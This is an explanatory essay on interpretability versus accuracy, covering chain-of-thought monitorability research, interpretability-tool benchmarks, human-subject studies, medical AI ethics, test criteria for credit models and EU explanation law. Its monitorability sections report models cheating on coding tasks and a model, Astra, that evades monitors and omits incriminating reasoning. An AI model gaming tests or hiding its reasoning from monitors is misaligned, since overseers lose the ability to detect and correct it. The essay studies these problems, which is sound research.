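If a monitor detects 80 of 100 runs in which a model cheated on a coding task and clears 95 of 100 honest runs, its score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing gets 0.25, and a monitor that flags every run gets 0. The score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates.

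OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses three kinds of tests. Some look for signs of a hint or another change to the task. Others use math problems that can be solved with any of a few theorems and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest use tasks such as impossible programming problems, where passing all the checks proves that the model cheated. The paper reports that reading the reasoning worked far better than looking only at actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on one test of whether a model had changed its answer to please the user.

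### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more calculation for every token it writes, so it may need to write down less of its work. OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal scores on science, mathematics and programming. It found that a smaller model that writes more reasoning could often replace a larger one that writes less. The smaller model was about as capable and easier to monitor, but it used more computation overall.

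Suppose the large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and the smaller one needs 8,000 tokens at a quarter of the cost per token (these numbers are invented). The smaller model's answer then costs twice as much. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the small loss of capability that remains if it doesn't pay for enough computation to fully match the large model.

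The tax is one of the few attempts by a major developer to measure what readability costs at roughly equal capability, and DARPA's chart had no such measurement. It is also a less serious problem than the accuracy gap, since a company can reduce it by spending money. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. A smaller model also can't replace a larger one on problems it can't solve however long it reasons, so this substitution is hardest for the most capable model available. Asking the model follow-up questions about its answer also improved monitorability, and a company pays for that only in the cases it wants to inspect.

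By December 2025, OpenAI had tracked monitorability through two large runs of reinforcement learning, the training that rewards models for correct answers, and had seen no meaningful decline. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. The company later released much of its test suite and added results for older models to its published safety reports, which makes it possible to follow the trend.

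### GPT-6 Astra

The trend reversed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released and reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

Even if Astra writes less, that can't fully explain its lower monitorability. Longer texts are easier to monitor, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models only at similar output lengths. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the technical report on Astra says that monitorability is significantly lower at most lengths.

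OpenAI stresses that its findings about Astra escaping detection come mostly from tests in which it told the model to avoid the monitors. It thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Yet *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the technical report as saying that the company's standard tests also show a decrease in monitorability. OpenAI adds that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more often stays within the limits people set. The company also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors that raised the flags relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

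It is unclear whether higher capability caused the decline, because the two models differ in many ways. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) discusses Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes its internal signals through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets the model do more of its work without producing text. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that when models reason without words, people can see less of their reasoning.

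Training may also reduce monitorability. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that this happens when the training reward differs from what the developers intended, and it reports some early success in reducing the damage. Developers could fix this kind of problem without giving up capability. A new design needn't reduce monitorability either. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once, instead of one token after another, was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, even though its reasoning was shorter.

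For now, reasoning at the frontier is becoming harder to monitor, measured by how much a monitor can detect in a given length of text. The evidence is a comparison of only two models from one company, but it is the first clear case in which the more capable model was also harder to read. This makes it more important to know whether tools for examining a model's internals could replace monitoring of its written reasoning, and OpenAI itself calls for methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

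### When the model's own account is missing or false

Testing those tools requires models whose real reasons are known. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small Google language model to follow hidden decision trees. Each model reads ten facts about a case, such as a car's colour and year, and answers yes or no. Its tree uses one to four of these facts. Some models learned to explain their answers truthfully, some learned to give false explanations based on other facts, and some got no training in explanation.

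An automated analyst, consisting of two OpenAI language models, saw ten cases with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. It then used its rule to predict the answers in 90 more cases. It could also have one extra source of information. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Extra information | Models without trained explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
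|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching measures how strongly each input affects the answer. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into features that people can label. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

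When the model's own explanation was accurate, no other method did better than asking for it. When the explanation was false or missing, relevance patching added a little, about 4 or 5 points. Circuit tracing and the autoencoder, which produce the most readable pictures of the model's internals, added nothing reliable. Relevance patching helped more when there was less evidence, adding about 10 points with three example cases instead of ten.

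Zhong and colleagues then checked what the tools were responding to. The scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, and they separated relevant from irrelevant facts with an AUC above 0.79. The autoencoder's scores did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. The autoencoder detected that the text mentioned a car's colour, for example, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

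Part of the gain from relevance patching was available without looking inside the models. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten cases got 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent for the three kinds of model. It had an unfair advantage, because it was designed for a hidden rule that was known to be a decision tree, and an auditor wouldn't normally know the rule's form.

These rules were simple enough to print on an index card. But when the trees used four facts, every method was right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Rudin and Breiman argued about whether a short and accurate rule exists for a given task. Here one existed by design, and analysts with ten examples and the best available tool still couldn't recover it from the network. A language model can therefore be opaque even when the task is simple.

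The models were small, the rules were artificial, and the analyst couldn't choose which cases to see, though a real auditor often could. The study used an open-source version of circuit tracing, so Anthropic's own tools might do better on its own models. But Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 on 78 attempts to improve the methods. It gained 1 or 2 points of accuracy, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information inside the models. On this measure, the methods have not yet made it much easier for people to predict an opaque model without a truthful account from the model itself.

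## Whether people understand the model and decide better

Researchers usually classify a model as interpretable or opaque by its form. A short decision tree counts as interpretable and a model made of 500 trees counts as opaque, whether or not anyone has tested how well people understand them. If a lender's staff understood the 500-tree model as well as the points score, they would understand no more by giving up accuracy to use the score. If they understood the score better but made no better decisions with it, the added understanding might not be worth the lost accuracy.

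### Students, houses and four systems

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested both the models and the people who might use them, using two public-policy tasks. The first was to predict which students would fail their final year, so that a school could tutor the quarter at greatest risk. The second was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that county tax assessors could inspect a quarter of all houses. The data were 1,044 records of Portuguese students and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington.

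Precision here is the share of real failures, or of really expensive houses, among the quarter that the model ranked highest.

| Model | Kind | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Opaque | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | Opaque | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Extra trees (another ensemble) | Opaque | 85% | 65% | 89% | 77% |
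| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | Interpretable | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | Interpretable | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The size of the accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models depends on the measure. The best opaque model led by one point on accuracy in both settings, while logistic regression was slightly ahead on AUC in both. On precision, the two kinds of model tied for students, but XGBoost led by 7 points for houses. If the assessors can visit 1,000 flagged houses, that lead means 70 more visits to correctly flagged ones.

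To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one opaque system, a random forest with or without SHAP credits for the case on screen, and one interpretable system, a linear formula or a tree diagram. People first saw the record of a student or a house and had to say what the model would predict. Then they saw a record with the model's output and had to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

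Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between opaque and interpretable systems on either task, and people rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. The particular model mattered more than whether it was opaque or interpretable. The linear formula was good for naming the main feature but poor for predicting outputs, and the tree diagram was the worst for naming the main feature. Of the 76 people who saw the tree for house prices, 30 named the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 named the grade. Many people apparently picked whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the instructions told them which features mattered most.

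Bell and colleagues think that extra information confused people. Those who reported being confused were much worse at predicting outputs, except when they had the forest without SHAP, which gave them the least to read. This explanation is plausible, but people who find such tasks hard may be both confused and wrong whatever they see.

The comparison also gave the opaque model some help, because everyone saw a ranking of the features by importance, even the people given the plain forest. A teacher who knows that the first-year grade matters most can guess that the model will predict "fail" for a student with a very low grade, without knowing how the trees combine. With about 160 answers for each kind of system in each setting, the study could easily have missed a difference of five points. People also saw the random forest rather than XGBoost, which performed best, and the forest's precision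 on houses was no better than the decision tree's. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model's form determines how well people understand it.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Bell and colleagues gave people different models, so a difference in understanding could come from the model or from its presentation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by keeping the predictions the same and varying only what people saw. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. They saw a model with either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction.

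As the researchers had expected, people with the visible two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. On ordinary apartments, people with any model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

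More surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct an absurd price than people who couldn't. The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights were again less likely to correct the mistake in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to US levels.

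Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, they asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, they showed some people a warning that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the model's mistake, but made no significant difference to those who saw one. So the harm seems to come from how people divide their attention, and a simple change to the screen can remove it.

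The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The same readable formula therefore helped experts who had time to look for faults, but hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. An interpretable model may be worth having for auditing even if it doesn't help the people who use it every day.

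### Do explanations improve decisions?

Later studies have not produced a simple answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. They offered help from an additive model and showed half of the groups its curves. Seeing the curves made people only slightly more willing to use the model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them significantly more willing to use it, so some control seems to have persuaded them more than seeing how the model worked.

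Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice without helping them reject bad advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even wrong ones, and did not make their final decisions more accurate.

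Other results are more favourable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) scores an explanation by how much it improves the accuracy of people's decisions. In a re-analysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the largest review so far, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to collect and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The average gain over people working alone was about half a standard deviation, and it was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

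That last finding is only a correlation between studies, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They also left out simple predictive models, so their review doesn't show whether a loan officer would do better with a points score than with a model made of 500 decision trees. Their other main result comes from the experiments that also tested the AI alone, where people with AI did *worse* on average than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation.

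Researchers also disagree about what kind of simplicity helps. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that user studies conflict over whether linear weights or rules help people more. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested how well people could tell which of two models was more accurate. The simplest explanation method worked best, but the number of features had no detectable effect.

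### From the model's accuracy to the decision's

These experiments are easier to compare if we separate the accuracy of a model from the accuracy of the decisions that people make with it. Take a doctor who sees a model's yes-or-no prediction and may overrule it. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right predictions that she wrongly rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong predictions that she catches. Then

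decision accuracy = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Here are three possible cases (the numbers are invented):

| System | *a* | *r* | *c* | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 90% | 10% | 20% | 83% |
| Interpretable, and the doctor uses it well | 87% | 5% | 40% | 88% |
| Interpretable, but the details distract her | 87% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The interpretable model is 3 points less accurate in both of the lower rows, but it leads to the best decisions in one and the worst in the other. If the doctor always followed the model, *r* and *c* would both be zero, and the doctor's decisions would be 3 points more accurate with the opaque model.

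The formula also makes the result about people accepting wrong advice seem less serious. Suppose an explanation makes the doctor trust the opaque model more, whether it is right or wrong, so that she rejects 5 percent of its right predictions instead of 10 and catches 10 percent of its wrong ones instead of 20. She gains 4.5 points and loses 1, because the model is right far more often than it is wrong. Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University argues similarly in *Disciplining Deliberation* that relying more on an AI can improve decisions overall even when some of the reliance is unjustified. Whether it does depends on how good people's decisions were without the AI and how serious the mistakes are that they no longer catch.

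### Would patients be better off with the less accurate system?

This matters most in medicine, where people have also argued hardest against giving up accuracy. In a 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions*, Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium for about half a century. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. Because a less accurate model puts their health at risk, London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for that risk.

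Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, turn the phrase around and say that a blanket preference for accuracy may be a lethal prejudice too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Patients benefit from what doctors do with a model's output, and an accurate output doesn't guarantee good treatment.
2. Doctors may refuse to use an accurate system, or misread it, and some of these failures are likelier when the system is opaque.
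3. Explanations added after training don't reliably prevent this, because they are approximate and often incomplete.
4. So a less accurate system that doctors understand will sometimes do patients more good.

The first premise seems clearly right. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems benefited patients. They added that how accurate a system needs to be depends on what the doctor uses it for. Some pathologists, for example, wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas of a slide for them to examine themselves. For them, knowing why the AI had picked an area could matter more than how often it was right.

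The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which supports two conclusions. One is that if doctors won't use opaque systems, a designer who wants to help patients has a practical reason to build interpretable ones, even if the doctors are merely prejudiced. The other is that the doctors are right, because they will make better use of a system they understand. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm err, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

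The experiments on apartments and bicycles complicate both conclusions. People were not significantly more willing to follow or choose a model when they could see how it worked, and in some conditions they caught fewer of its mistakes. But the participants were amateurs with little at stake. Radiologists know what a breast implant looks like on a mammogram and might well use AsymMirai's red box better than the public uses regression weights, but this would need to be tested.

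London's position survives much of this criticism because he objects to a blanket preference and allows for evidence of a compensating benefit. A trial finding that patients did better with the less accurate system would give him the assurance he asks for. Hatherley and colleagues don't want to ban opaque systems, and they concede that it will often be uncertain in advance which system will help patients more. They disagree with London mainly about which system to prefer before anyone has run the trial.

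London starts from the principle that known risks to patients need a known benefit to offset them. This seems the better default when the accuracy gap is large and doctors mostly follow the model, but it is weaker when the gap is small. His comparison with aspirin also gives the other side a little support, because doctors trusted aspirin after seeing what it did for patients. An opaque system whose only evidence is a high AUC on stored scans has been shown to predict well, but its effect on patients has not yet been shown.

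### Two scores and two values

"Trade-off" has two meanings in this debate. A formal trade-off exists when none of the most accurate models meets a given definition of interpretability. A value trade-off exists when people can't have both good decisions and the things they want interpretability for, such as safety, trust and accountability. London and many others infer the value trade-off from the formal one. Fazelpour argues that this inference can fail in three ways.

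Scores for accuracy and interpretability may not measure what people care about. One health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could get better at predicting costs without getting better at finding the people who needed care. In one study of interpretability, a simple decision tree was meant to earn people's trust, but they trusted its predictions less after learning where they came from, so giving up accuracy for that kind of simplicity would not have achieved its purpose.

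A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions when it is one member of a team. Suppose a doctor is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and asks a specialist, who is always right, whenever she and a model disagree. Model A is wrong about 5 patients, all among the 10 she gets wrong. Model B is wrong about 8 patients, all of whom she gets right. With model A, she and the model agree on the wrong answer for 5 patients, so she doesn't ask the specialist about them. With model B, they are never both wrong, so the specialist corrects every mistake, but she has to ask about 18 patients instead of 5, which may be too many. Interpretability can help in a similar way if it lets the doctor see when to give her own knowledge more weight than the model's prediction.

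Finally, a comparison on fixed test data leaves out the effects of later updates. A doctor who has used a system for a year learns where it tends to go wrong. An update may raise its average accuracy but introduce mistakes in cases where she had good reason to trust it. Developers can avoid this by allowing only updates that fit what users have learned to expect. This may sacrifice some accuracy but improve the decisions people make with the model over time.

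Fazelpour shows that a gap between two scores doesn't prove a conflict between two values. His argument can't show how often the conflict is real, and he expects some conflicts to remain. They will probably occur where the model's output is acted on without human review. If the lender refuses applicants automatically, nobody catches the model's mistakes, so a points score that is wrong about 20 more applicants in every 1,000 leads to 20 more wrong decisions. The lender, or a regulator, then has to decide whether having a score that applicants can check justifies those extra wrong decisions.

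## Tests for saying that the trade-off has gone

Anyone who claims that the trade-off has disappeared in practice should be able to say what result would prove them wrong. Five conditions would make the claim testable:

1. The accuracy gap is smaller than a margin that people fixed before they saw the results.
2. The opaque model in the comparison is the best of its day, and so is the interpretable one.
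3. Both sides had the same data, computing power and expert labour, or the comparison includes the cost of the difference.
4. The explanation is faithful to the model, and the people it is for pass a test of understanding.
5. The result holds across tasks, and it goes on holding as opaque models improve.

If any one of these were missing, a misleading result could pass. The following example shows how, using the lender's two models and invented numbers.

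### A margin fixed beforehand

The lender tests its 500 trees and its points score on the 2,000 applicants it kept back. The trees have an AUC of 0.800 and the score has 0.792, a gap of 0.008. Another 2,000 applicants would give a slightly different gap, so the analysts calculate a 95 percent confidence interval to allow for chance in which applicants were in the test data. The interval runs from −0.009 to 0.025. Because it includes zero, they could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the models. But it also includes gaps as large as 0.025, about three times the one they measured. Testing fewer applicants would widen the interval and make it easier to report no difference.

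A margin prevents this. The lender says in advance how large a gap it would accept, for example 0.01, and claims success only if the whole interval lies below that figure. With 20,000 test applicants the interval narrows to between 0.003 and 0.013, so the lender still can't claim success, because the upper end is above 0.01. The margin has to be set in advance because a lender that had already seen this interval could choose 0.015 and pass.

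The margin should depend on what the errors cost. Suppose the lender makes 50,000 loans a year, and with the points score 75 more of them go to people who default. If each default costs €4,000, the gap costs €300,000 a year, or €37,500 for every 0.001 of AUC, assuming that the cost rises in proportion. The lender or its regulator can then decide how much a score that applicants can check is worth, and convert the sum into a margin:

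| Value of a checkable score, per year | Margin | Verdict when the interval is 0.003 to 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| €75,000 | 0.002 | The gap is too large |
| €375,000 | 0.010 | Undecided |
| €600,000 | 0.016 | The gap is small enough |

The models and the data are the same in every row. To settle the middle case in the score's favour, the lender would need about 125,000 test applicants, or two and a half years of loans, even if the gap stayed at exactly 0.008. The calculation also leaves out the losses of good customers whom the lender wrongly refuses, which a regulator might want to count.

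### The best rival of the day

Suppose the lender had instead compared its score with an ensemble it built in 2010, which has an AUC of 0.780. The score would be ahead by 0.012, but this would show only that the lender's old model was poor, even if applicants understood the score perfectly and its lead were as large in every country where the lender works.

The same condition rules out using an old method such as CART to represent interpretable models, a practice Rudin complained about. But newer methods aren't always better. Rudin mentions the company Interpretable AI, whose optimised decision trees reportedly did no better than CART in many of its own 2017 comparisons, and sometimes did worse. So the lender should try several recent methods of each kind, including a tabular foundation model, and choose the best of each kind before anyone looks at the test data.

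### Months of expert work

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of work. Experts in the field have to decide what counts as interpretable and help to build the model's input columns. She thinks the work is worth it for high-stakes decisions, because analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. But she says many organisations have no analysts with the right training.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and "efficiency", by which they mean the specialist work needed to set up an interpretable model. They don't say how many hours it takes. Black hole imaging shows why specialists' time can be the scarcest resource. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observes for about a week in most years, and its astronomers are already far behind. Their first image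 of the black hole in the galaxy M87, from data collected in 2017, came out in 2019, and the image from the 2018 data came out in 2024. A planned expansion would extend the observations to about three months a year. Interpretable models didn't cause this backlog, but a method that took specialists another year to set up could make it worse, even if it were just as accurate.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin counts what extra time and skill can do for interpretable models but doesn't ask how well people could explain a black box with the same resources. They want both approaches to get equal resources before anyone compares them. In the lender's case, this could decide the result. Suppose its score has an AUC of 0.765 after a month of specialist work and 0.792 after a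 year, while the trees go from 0.795 to 0.800. The gaps are then:

| | Score after 1 month | Score after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trees after 1 month | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Trees after 12 months | 0.035 | 0.008 |

If the specialist spends a year on the score and a month on the trees, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.002 to 0.008, so the score passes with a margin of 0.01. If the trees also benefit from a year of work, perhaps because she trains them on the columns she built for the score, the result is undecided again.

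At €10,000 a month, the year of work costs the lender €120,000 once, whereas the extra defaults cost it €300,000 every year. For a lender a tenth of the size, the same gap would cost only €30,000 a year, but the specialist would still cost €120,000. The main expense of interpretability is therefore lost accuracy for large lenders and labour for small ones.

Crook and colleagues add time to the trade-off as a third dimension. If time is fixed, developers may have to give up some performance for a better explanation, but with more time they may be able to improve both. The trade-off also depends on the domain, which determines how complicated the patterns are, and on the risks, which determine how much weight each quality deserves. They suggest that explanation may matter more in a court and performance more in a hospital.

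Crook and colleagues would have developers add up what each plan costs over time, including the cost of waiting. Suppose the lender's current system loses €50,000 a month more than either new model would. The trees are ready after one month, so waiting 11 more months for the score costs €550,000, over four times the specialist's pay. The lender could avoid most of that by using the trees in the meantime and replacing them later, an option people seldom consider when they argue about which model is better. The proposal's weak point is that it needs a number for explainability, and Crook and colleagues don't say how to get one. A pass mark for explanations is less ambitious but easier to apply.

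### An explanation that is true and that people understand

An opaque image classifier with a heatmap could easily meet the conditions on accuracy, rivals and labour. The heatmap highlights the parts of the photograph that most affected the output, takes little work to produce, and leaves the classifier unchanged. But Rudin shows two heatmaps of one photograph, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. A viewer can see which parts of the photograph affected the output, but not why the network scored the husky higher than the flute.

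Crook and colleagues think Rudin is too pessimistic about such tools, because people can test them. They cite a check by Adebayo and colleagues that two heatmap methods passed and a third, Guided Backpropagation, failed. They admit that even a faithful heatmap can leave out less important features, a serious omission for someone looking for bias. So a fidelity test needs to start from a particular question. For the refused applicant, the question could be which change would have got her the loan. The lender could rerun the trees on every change it recommends and require that at least 99 percent of the changes reverse the decision.

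The lender also needs to test its explanations on people, because a printout of all 6,000 questions in the trees would be perfectly faithful but too long to follow. It might show 200 refused applicants three possible changes and require at least 80 percent to pick the one that would have got them approved, compared with the third who would pick it by guessing. The points score should have to pass the same test, because experiments have found that people don't reliably understand a model better when its form is simple. Crook and colleagues point out that even a decision tree may stop being explainable if it grows large enough.

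Doboszewski and Elder think some users can do without explanations. They would trust an opaque method for routine images of black holes if astronomers had trained it on a wide enough range of possibilities, kept track of its biases, and tested it where other methods had already given answers. For anything new, they would also want independent methods to agree with it. This seems reasonable for black holes, but a lender can't check its model as thoroughly, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doboszewski and Elder also accept that people may have a right to know the reasons for decisions about them, a problem that doesn't arise in astronomy.

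### Other tasks and next year's rival

A model can do very well on one source of data and fail on another that looks much the same. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that could estimate how much matter the universe contains to within about 10 percent from a single simulated galaxy, but failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. That network was opaque, but a points score tuned to one bank's customers could fail at another bank in the same way. Anyone who claims that the trade-off has gone should therefore list the tasks in advance, as with the margin. The claim can be limited to one area. It would be useful to know that the trade-off has gone for consumer credit, which is where the claim is most likely to be true.

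Crook and colleagues doubt that the trade-off will ever disappear everywhere, because they expect some domains to contain "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that simple models can't learn. Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it too. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers spent decades building features by hand for images and language, and that networks which learned their own features did much better. Nearly everyone can understand a sentence, but nobody has managed to write down how in terms that a computer can use. This is good evidence against a general claim that the trade-off has gone, but much weaker evidence against the same claim about tabular data, where people have already built the features.

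A correct finding that the trade-off has gone can later become false. If a new opaque model reaches an AUC of 0.815 on the lender's test data next year, the gap will grow from 0.008 to 0.023. The points score will be as good as it was, but choosing it will mean giving up more accuracy, so the trade-off will have returned.

Analysts can make a verdict last longer by repeating the comparison over several years to see whether interpretable models keep up, or by showing that luck limits how well any model can predict the outcome, which leaves a new rival little room to improve. If a rival does better, the table contains a pattern that the score has missed. If the analysts find this pattern within a year and raise the score's performance to 0.810, the gap was only a delay. That could happen after every advance in opaque models, so that there would nearly always be a gap, even though each one was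 temporary.

### Rudin's rule and "sufficient interpretability"

Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling one anyway might count as a kind of false advertising. She expects companies to resist, since a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its profits once anyone can do the calculation. She therefore suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. She concedes that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

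The rule would need a margin, because otherwise a seller could keep its black box by beating the best interpretable model by 0.001. It would also need to assign the burden of proof. With a margin of 0.01, the lender's interval of 0.003 to 0.013 doesn't show whether the gap is larger or smaller than the margin. The lender would therefore have to switch to the points score if it had to prove that the gap is larger, but could keep its trees if the regulator had to prove that it is smaller. Rudin puts the burden on the companies, which seems right, since they have the data and the least reason to look for an alternative.

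Rudin's second proposal is weaker. Companies that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The lender would publish AUCs of 0.800 for its black box and 0.792 for its interpretable model, and let others judge whether the difference justified the black box. It could cheat by reporting the interpretable model it built in a month, which had an AUC of only 0.765. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need access to the data to show that a more accurate interpretable model was possible.

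In the Financial Conduct Authority's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), two of the British regulator's staff and one from the Bank of England propose a different standard, "sufficient interpretability". They assume that explanations require either some loss of accuracy or extra work, and want society to find the point where the benefits justify the loss or the work. That point depends on the decision and on who is asking. A borrower who is refused a loan may want only the main reasons and what to change next time, while the manager responsible for the model needs to understand much more. The three think that giving up even a little accuracy may be unwise when a patient is critically ill.

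Their example is a model that predicts which borrowers will fall behind on their mortgages. They used boosted trees to make the predictions, applied an explanation tool to individual predictions, and built a simpler model only to help people see why some mortgages counted as high-risk. Rudin's rule would have required them to look first for an equally accurate interpretable model. The only interpretable models they mention beating are simple decision trees, which are a weak baseline.

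"Sufficient interpretability" fits varied real cases better than a single rule does, and it allows for uses where hardly anyone wants an explanation, such as heating an office. But almost any explanation could count as sufficient unless someone sets a minimum standard. The FCA article leaves that standard to later debate and warns that explanation tools may give only an indication of how a black box works.

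### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of the question that Edwards and Veale had discussed in 2017. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automatic credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the firm showed her suggested very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as unable to pay.

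The judges held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions that a computer makes alone. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complicated. The judges added that a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

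An expert in Vienna had wanted the firm to hand over much more, including its formula and a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that the woman could check the explanation. The judges didn't require that much. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then check whether the explanation is faithful, though the person who received it may not be able to.

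*Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when a person decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if the decision has a serious enough effect. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

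It is less clear when people can use this right. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. The new date for systems in fields such as employment and essential services is 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions listed in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are on the list, so a refused applicant might have to wait until December 2027.

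The lender can probably meet these requirements without closing the accuracy gap. It could tell the applicant which facts it used, and that she would have got the loan if her balances had been below half of her limit. The judges had this kind of statement in mind, and the lender can give it without changing the trees. Günther and colleagues doubted that such statements could satisfy Article 86. The judges' remark about the GDPR suggests that they could, but courts will decide.

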